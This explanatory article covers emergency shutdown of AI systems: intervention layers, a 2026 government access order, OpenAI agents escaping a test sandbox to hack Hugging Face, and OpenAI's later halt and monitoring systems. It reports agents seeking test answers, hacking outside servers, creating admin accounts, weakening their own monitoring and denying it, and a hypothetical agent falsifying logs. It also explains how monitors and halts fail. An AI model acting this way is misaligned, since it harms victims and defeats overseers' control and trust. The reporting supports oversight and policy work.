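# Emergency shutdown and geographic restriction of AI systems: authority, procedure and breach notification

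## What is an emergency shutdown or geographic restriction of an AI system?

An emergency shutdown of an AI system, usually called a "kill switch" in politics, quickly stops the system to end or prevent serious harm. A geographic restriction limits where a system may run or where people may use it. Companies and the US government used such measures in the summer of 2026, when most of the rules that would govern them were only proposals, as they still are.

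The idea of an emergency shutdown comes from industry, where refineries and chemical plants use safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies the idea to AI, defining a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. With AI, there may be a great many of these processes running in several places. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that there is no red button or single plug to pull because the strongest systems run across multiple computers.

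### One request, from the user to a data centre and back

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio types a question into a legal research tool. The software firm that sells the tool is the operator. It runs the service but did not train the AI model that will write the answer. The firm's program adds instructions to the question and sends the text to a data centre belonging to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Specialised chips there hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model. The chips calculate the next fragment of the reply by combining the text with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and they repeat this until the reply is complete. This is called inference. The answer then travels back through the operator's program to the lawyer's screen, usually within seconds.

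The developer, the company that trained the model, may own most of this route or have no part in it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its own chat service and also offers its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After a government order forced it to withdraw a model in June 2026, Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and promised to restore it on the three cloud platforms as fast as it could, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

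Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when Anthropic serves a model remotely, the weights never leave its servers. The company can therefore end everyone's access by no longer responding to requests. A developer that publishes its weights for download gives up that option. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in in July 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published the model's weights, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so Z.ai could not have shut down that copy.

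Many systems now do more than answer questions, which further complicates a shutdown. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can work through a task in hundreds or thousands of steps. By the time someone wants to stop an agent, it may have created accounts, copied files and started programs on other machines, all of which can remain after the model stops running.

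### The measures and what they look like

In the clearest example of an emergency shutdown, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of one of its own internal research models on 25 July 2026, after the model had driven a break-in at another firm. The model could then no longer produce output or learn.

Graduated measures are steps short of a shutdown or geographic restriction, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or suspending some users. Anthropic added one to its model Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks certain cybersecurity tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Other requests go through as before, but the classifier catches more harmless programming requests than its predecessor did.

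In the simplest form of geographic restriction, a service refuses connections from a given country. A restriction can also depend on who the user is. In late June 2026 the US government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations, while other partners in the US and abroad continued to wait for access. The order that had closed the model applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including those living in the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have satisfied it.

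Access controls restrict who may use a model, its weights or the systems around it, and from where. An access-control breach is any failure of these controls, such as a thief copying the weights, an outsider getting into a restricted model, or a model reaching systems closed to it. In May 2026, a team inside OpenAI observed agents on the internet without permission. This was a breach even though no human intruder took part and nobody noticed anything leaving the company at the time.

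### Deciding, ordering and carrying out

Shutting down an AI system involves three roles, though public debate tends to treat it as one act by one party. Someone judges that the system is dangerous enough to stop, someone with authority orders the shutdown, and someone with technical control over the chips, accounts or network, called the intervention owner, carries it out. One company can hold all three roles, but in the order against Anthropic they were split between different parties.

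On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government cited national security and that its letter contained no specifics. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

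The judgment behind the order was disputed from the start. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called this a grave weakness and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. In its later tests, every model it tried, including some much weaker ones, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its results are specific and other researchers could repeat the tests. That can't be said of the evidence the government had shared with Anthropic by 12 June, which the company described as verbal.

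Anthropic disagreed with the decision but obeyed the order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The order was binding while it lasted, although the government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein judged export control law the most likely basis and noted that nobody had enforced that law before to control access to an AI model.

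Proposals for new law mostly concern the first role. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if US officials tried to stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could do so both quickly and lawfully. It criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) makes the broader criticism that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The two criticisms are related, because an official who does not know what the switch turns off can hardly judge whether using it is proportionate.

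### The break-in at Hugging Face

Legislatures took up the subject because of an incident in which no government played a part. On 21 July 2026, less than six weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, gives the fullest account of the dates. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, inside a sandbox, an environment meant to have no open route to the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was far more active in it. Running as agents, the two models looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it, and inferred that Hugging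 Face might host the answers.

One warning came around 26 May, when the internal team that saw agents on the internet also saw them leaving messages for one another on an internal server. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious traffic. The responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. They could have stopped the run at that point, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need.

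On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked credentials and, over two days, closed the routes they knew about. These graduated measures appeared sensible. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the public internet again with a new message board. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was when they took the earlier steps.

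Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from end to end by an autonomous agent system. By then the company had reported the incident to law enforcement, but it did not know which model had carried out the attack or whose model it was. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company's repairs included better alerting, so that a serious signal would reach a person within minutes on any day.

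OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from the news. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. By then agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

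OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own clean-up. That day OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test from starting again. Its responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and initially cut off all outbound network access for the research workloads. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked away the weights. OpenAI halted all training and inference of the model on 25 July. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version, which had little traffic.

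OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but according to the later report, the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public and six days after the intrusion there ended. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cited Reuters reporting to the same effect before the full dates were known. In the same statement, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own infrastructure before the two companies' teams spoke.

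Hugging Face shut the agents out of its servers, but it could not switch them off, and for several days it did not know whom to ask. Only OpenAI could end the runs. It stopped ExploitGym within a day of deciding to, so missing equipment explains little of the delay. The problem arose earlier, when staff saw part of what was happening on 27 June and judged it tolerable. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

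Writers on AI safety use "loss of control" for a situation in which a system acts outside its operator's instructions and the operator cannot readily stop it. The July 2026 incident meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second. The agents got around a partial fix in about three days, which should worry anyone who relies on graduated measures, but they did not prevent the full stop. Still, nine days passed between the first stop and the discovery of the last running version, even though this happened inside a single company that owned the model and had strong reasons to hurry.

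OpenAI describes all of these steps as its own choice and mentions no order from any authority. On 23 July, two members of the US House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain powerful systems to support throttling, suspension and shutdown, according to TechTarget. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI paused some of its model work, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena.

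The June order and the July break-in leave the same three questions open. The first is who may order an AI system to stop, since the people who see the danger, the people with legal authority and the people operating the system may belong to different organisations. The second is what evidence an order needs, how narrow it must be, and how a company can contest an order it thinks is mistaken. The third is whom a company must tell when its access controls fail, and how soon. In the days after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

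## Which parts of an AI system can be switched off, and who controls them?

In July 2026, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of its agents, so it could use several controls on them, from revoking credentials to halting the model itself. In many commercial services, different companies hold these controls, and an official who wants a system stopped first has to find out which company holds which one.

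Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort the possible interventions by level, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners and allows both narrow and broad actions. At the network level, for example, someone can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. Broader actions tend to stop more activity unrelated to the incident.

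The table below applies this scheme to seven layers. The speeds are rough estimates, because few owners have published timings. They apply to an owner who has already found the right target and is willing to act.

| Layer | Intervention owner | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely speed | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chips | Utility or grid operator for mains power; data-centre operator for backup power and chips | Turn off one chip or server | Disconnect a site from the grid and stop its generators | Minutes for a chip; hours or days for a site if the operator resists | One interrupted job, or every customer at the site |
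| Data centre | Data-centre operator | Turn off one customer's machines | Close the building | Minutes to hours | Other customers in the building |
| Cloud account | Cloud provider | Stop one rented server | Suspend the customer's whole account | Minutes | The customer's unrelated services |
| Model serving | Whoever runs that copy: developer, cloud provider or operator | Disable one capability or version | Stop all inference of the model | Seconds to hours | Every product and user relying on the model |
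| User accounts and keys | The company that issued them | Revoke one key | Suspend an operator or a whole class of users | Seconds to minutes | All of an operator's customers, if they share its key |
| Agent software | The operator running the agent | Halt one request or session | Halt every agent in a company | Seconds to minutes | Half-finished tasks and the work that depends on them |
| Network | Data centre, internet provider and the networks between them | Block one address | Cut off a site or region | Minutes for one address; unpredictable for many networks | Everyone who shares the connection |

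### Power, chips and buildings

Cutting the electricity to a data centre may not switch off the AI system inside, because engineers design data centres to survive a power cut. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line went down outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they had lost their grid connection. A utility could therefore disconnect a site and leave the AI system running until the fuel ran out. Stopping the generators takes someone inside the building, and an operator willing to do that could turn off the servers instead.

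The data-centre operator can also be more exact than the utility, because it can turn off one customer's machines and leave the rest running. But it often cannot see what those machines are computing. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers and the operator supplies the space, power and cooling, so someone else has to tell the operator which servers to turn off. If nobody knows, the operator can only shut down the whole building, which may also house the systems of hospitals, shops and banks.

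Some proposals would put the switch in the chip. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar design, which adds a small second processor holding a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically. The regulator could stop the chip by revoking the certificate or letting it lapse. The licensing authority would then control the switch, wherever the chip was and whoever had bought it.

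That reach is also the main objection. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that such chips would cost American manufacturers business and make users in the US and abroad worry that the US government could shut down their computing. HotHardware added that the mechanism would be a tempting target for hackers. Anyone who stole a licensing key could stop a great deal of lawful work at once.

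The technology for chip licensing is also unfinished. It is still a proposal that nobody could rely on in an emergency today. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades possible controls by technological readiness. Controls built into chips get the lowest grade, for ideas that lack working prototypes or leave important parts undefined. Controls applied by a data centre get the highest, which means they face no technical hurdle. According to Axios's slightly more favourable account, versions of chip licensing technology exist, but engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to get round them.

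### Accounts, models and agents

A cloud provider knows which servers a customer has rented and who pays for them. It can stop one server or suspend the customer's whole account. Suspension does not necessarily delete stored data, so if the account holds a copy of a model's weights, the provider has to lock that copy too. Otherwise, the customer could start the model again once the account reopened.

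Model-serving software takes in requests, passes them to running copies of a model and returns the answers. A busy service runs many copies at once, so stopping one sends its traffic to the others. Whoever runs the service has to remove every copy from use to withdraw the model. A company that runs every copy itself can do this quickly, but the disruption spreads just as quickly. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. An operator that can switch to another model will lose less than one whose whole product depends on the model that stopped.

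Accounts and keys allow much finer control. Programs usually reach a hosted model through an application programming interface, or API, and send a secret string called a key with each request. The provider uses the key to recognise the customer and can refuse any request that carries it. But thousands of people may share one key. For example, a company that sells a legal research tool may send every lawyer's questions under its own key. The provider can block that key, which cuts off all the lawyers at once, but only the company can block an individual lawyer.

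Switches for agents work on the software that gives a model its tools and permissions. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. The claim that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it comes from the seller, but blocking credentials is a sensible design because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Companies buy such switches voluntarily, and a switch can reach only the agents and credentials that a company has placed under the switch's control.

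### The network

The network layer has more owners than any other. A data centre's operator can unplug its connection, and an internet provider can block an address within minutes, but isolating a site against its operator's will is much harder. Colgan and colleagues note that officials would have to reach many private companies, that any path they missed would be a problem, and that the legal powers for isolating a site are ill-suited, untested or both.

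In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop an AI system from spreading. Networks find each other by announcing which addresses they can reach. One approach would be for the large backbone companies to withdraw their announcements all at once, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. However, many of those companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find routes through smaller networks.

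The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so the system looks easier to stop. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown, and software that already had the addresses would not need to look them up. Vermeer also considered physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. There are more than a thousand of these, as well as satellites, private links and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables.

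All of these methods would do immense harm to finance, public safety and traffic control. At best they would hold the AI system in place, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. The network is more useful for isolating one known site while its owner shuts the machines down.

### A user misusing a hosted model

If someone opens an account with a developer and uses its hosted model to write malicious software, the developer's monitoring can flag the requests. The weights are on servers the developer controls, so every request passes through its checks, and the account shows which requests belong together. One employee can then revoke the account's key in minutes without affecting anyone else.

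If the man comes back under another name, the developer can try blocking his internet address or the program he uses to send requests. Feldgoise and colleagues list filtering addresses, limiting API access, blocking harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent) and disconnecting chips as options against a malicious user. Disconnecting a chip seems the worst option for an ordinary hosted service, which spreads requests over many chips. It would interrupt other people's work, and the man's next request would go to another chip.

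If a malicious user reaches the model through another company's product, the developer may see only that company's API key, and its narrowest switch would then cut off all of the company's customers. The company that operates the product can suspend a single user, so the developer needs to reach someone there who can act at once. Neither company can recall malicious software the model has already written. That software runs without the model, so the victims' security staff and the police have to stop it.

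### An agent on rented servers at several providers

Colgan and colleagues describe a much harder case. A developer licenses the weights of a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

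Suppose the agent has also rented servers from two cloud providers in the firm's name and copied itself to them. The switches that worked against the man with the hosted model now have little effect. The agent runs its own copies of the weights, so the developer has no key to revoke, and the licence gives the developer no control over the machines. The firm could halt the agent on its leased servers but does not know anything is wrong. Each cloud provider could suspend its account within minutes but sees only a customer who pays the bills. The colocation operator could turn off the leased machines, but the two cloud copies would keep running.

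Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms to slow the spread of a rogue system. These checks might stop an agent posing as an invented customer, but would be less useful here because the agent is acting under the name of a real firm that the providers have already verified.

The first sign of trouble would probably come from a victim, who would see the break-in but not the AI system behind it. In July 2026 Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in, and the same OpenAI models had also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the same difficulty in an exercise where participants acted as senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifies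 working out who or what was behind the attack as a key need. Investigators would have to compare evidence from several victims, trace the traffic to servers, and then persuade each server's owner that a paying customer was dangerous.

They would also have to act together. If one provider suspended the agent's account on Monday and another on Tuesday, the surviving copy could rent replacements in between. Colgan and colleagues make a similar point about cutting power, which is unlikely to work if a system can move to other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. Here, the colocation operator and both cloud providers would need to act within the same few minutes, while the victims closed the accounts the agent had created. If any of them refused, the plan could fail, and although a court order might overcome the refusal, it would take time.

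An automatic trigger would not solve this problem if it relied on the firm's false logs. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to trading halts on stock exchanges, for accidental loss of control, in which systems interact in ways nobody intended. He recommends deliberate, escalating measures authorised by officials against a system that works to undermine human control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices. Detecting the problem in the weeks before a shutdown may therefore matter more than the few minutes in which the providers act together.

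### Copies the developer cannot reach

The developer in that case could not switch the model off because it had handed over the weights. A developer cannot switch off any copy that someone else holds, although its remaining options depend on how that person got the copy.

Publishing the weights gives up the most control. Z.ai could take GLM-5.2 off its download page, but every copy already downloaded would keep working. People can also modify open weights, and Somani and colleagues note that they may do so with little oversight, which makes danger harder to detect. To keep some control over published models, researchers have explored making them run only on particular hardware or making them impossible to retrain for new dangerous tasks. Barnett and colleagues gave both ideas their lowest readiness grade in July 2025. They gave their highest grade to limiting the release of dangerous models,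 because it needs no new technology. However, that decision has to be made before publication, and it doesn't affect weights that are already public.

For the same technical reason, the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy, and its location may be unknown. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues note, the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce it. After a theft, the developer can fix the security flaw and warn the authorities, but whoever owns the servers and network connection the thief uses controls the means of shutting down the stolen copy.

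Copies held by customers and other cloud companies are easier to trace because the developer knows who received them. A contract may require a customer to stop using a model on request, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing this and must take a customer who refuses to court. When a large cloud company serves the model, an experienced security team may be able to shut it off, but that team works for the cloud company rather than the developer.

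It is uncertain whether anyone could stop a model that had spread widely. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. They do not know whether it is technically feasible to shut down one that has spread across personal computers, and they suggest research into measures such as turning off parts of the electrical grid. Vermeer examined a more extreme option, nuclear explosions in space whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The effect on shielded computers is unknown, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer judged that this may not be a viable option.

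### Checking that a shutdown happened

Sending a request is the quickest way to check whether a hosted model has been switched off. If the service refuses, that customer's access has ended, but the company may still be running the model for its own staff. This test could not have shown whether OpenAI's research model was running, because the public never had access to it.

The company's own records are more informative but require more trust. They can show when each job stopped, who gave the command and whether anyone opened the weights afterwards. A company that wants to keep a model running has a reason to alter them, and an agent with access to the logging system might have one too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the tool that monitored them. The records are easier to trust if another organisation, such as a cloud provider, keeps its own set to compare with the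 company's.

Physical checks depend less on what the company reports. Barnett and colleagues propose inspections of data centres and continuous monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras, and give both their highest readiness grade. They also suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a chip factory has closed. The same methods could help show that a data centre had shut down, if inspectors measured the power from its generators as well as its grid connection. These are proposals, and inspectors would need a legal right to enter.

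Narrower shutdowns are harder to verify. A closed data centre uses little electricity and has no running servers, but one that has stopped one model and kept twenty others running may look much the same from outside as before. To confirm that the one model has stopped, an inspector has to know what the chips are computing. Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest grade to both software and chip-based methods of monitoring this, and warn that software may be easier to subvert. An authority that chooses a less disruptive measure may therefore have to accept weaker proof that it worked.

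Even perfect evidence from one site does not show whether copies exist elsewhere. Investigators can follow records of where the weights went, search the accounts and machines that received them, and watch for the same behaviour to return, but they cannot prove that they have found every copy. OpenAI found one more running version of its own research model four days after halting the model.

Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. He argues that the restrictions must stay in place until neutralisation is complete, because dormant copies could otherwise restart. The providers renting servers to the agent should therefore keep its accounts suspended and its network connections blocked while investigators search for other copies, even after every known machine has stopped.

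## Who can stop a model inside the company that runs it?

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to stop its agents in July 2026, but it ended the runs more than three weeks after security staff first looked at them. It has since rewritten much of its procedure for stopping a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the revised procedure. The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it.

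OpenAI's policy divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. During external deployment, outside people and organisations use it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

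### From the on-call engineer to the board

The first people who can stop a run are the staff who answer its alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out a new rule for them. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

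In June, on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. The August rule instead treats doubt as a reason to stop. But it covers only the highest-priority alerts, and OpenAI's staff still decide what counts as conclusive.

More senior people make the larger decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, headed by chief executive Sam Altman, can approve or reject the recommendations, so the group has no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Under the November policy, the advisory group may review decisions at each stage, so there may be some it does not review.

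In the framework, OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches the next level, "Critical", needs such safeguards even during development. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards that are adequate for that level. The promise is firm, but OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold, writes the standards and decides when the risk is sufficiently small.

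OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, although Fortune notes that EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations in the EU and California. It uses legal thresholds based on computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An employee deciding whether to stop a model may have to consult both.

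### The August pause

OpenAI's first pause began immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company stopped inference by its most advanced models in any research run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each job separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, citing the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring to more runs.

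The pause was partial. Fortune reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Some work on Astra went ahead under the strictest security controls. Many other Astra jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments, starting with work on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). Before going ahead with the largest run, the company wanted to study model behaviour in smaller runs, confirm that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

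OpenAI published the decision in its own name without saying who had made it. TechSpot pointed out that the company also gave no dates for the start of the slowdown or the return to its normal pace. Outsiders could therefore learn roughly what had stopped, but could not check whether it had stopped for the full two weeks.

OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and by 1 September it believed that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by 1 September. That was a sensible precaution, but it also shows how a promise to halt can become a set of partial restrictions, with the company deciding which work is safe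 enough to continue.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was working on a search task and was supposed to use an offline copy of the web. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it found a gap in the domain name system (DNS) filtering and used it to send a question to a public chatbot outside the company.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the August rule, staff who could not dismiss a highest-priority alert should have paused the run within half an hour.

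IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach the internet. Monitoring worked as assumed, but the automatic stop that should have limited the damage failed.

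OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. Again it wrote only that "we" had decided. It said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and running further adversarial tests of the system. It also told the Associated Press that it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

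The pause applied to internal research. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI said it would not resume the affected run and would instead start a new one with more alignment training.

OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, and the public learned of it on 25 September. The company's wording indicates that it decided on the wider pause after stopping the single run, so the dates do not show how long other powerful models kept training after the escape.

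Before restarting, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of its network. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a broader redesign. Frontier training now takes place offline, and the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. In these tests, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. These results show why OpenAI cannot rely on containment alone.

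### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI responded to the failed shutdown with a central system that tracks research jobs and can cut off their access to a model. This stops a job because every research job needs inference to continue. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI can pause a training job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To pause a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed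 by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

This design works whether or not the researcher who wrote a job included a way to stop it. It also fails closed: if Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software blocks all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. An agent therefore could not keep itself running by disabling Control Room. But a fault in this one system could also halt a great deal of legitimate research. Control Room covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI has a separate way to take a model down from its public services.

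The 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to stop the job. On 20 September, the alert took up to 15 minutes, and the manual stop took another two and a half hours. A reliable automatic halt could have removed most of the second delay, but it would not have sped up the alert.

Control Room also cannot undo what an agent has already done or reach copies of the weights outside OpenAI. Axios reported that during the July incident, another internal model found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Staff therefore still have to revoke credentials and search for other programs after a halt.

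### When agents weaken the monitoring

An automatic halt depends on the monitoring that triggers it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

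For an emergency stop, the agents' motive matters less than the effect of their actions. The jobs stop if Control Room fails, but they continue if a monitor keeps running without reporting what it should, because Control Room then receives no instruction, just as when the agents behave well. It would be safer to treat any unexplained change to the monitoring as a reason to pause, and to deny the agents' credentials access to the monitor's settings.

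OpenAI's August monitoring system gives some protection against a monitor being fooled, but not against an agent that can switch the detectors off. Its first detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The internal detectors are valuable because written reasoning can mislead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning does not always give an accurate picture of its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference being monitored.

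### Stopping by choice

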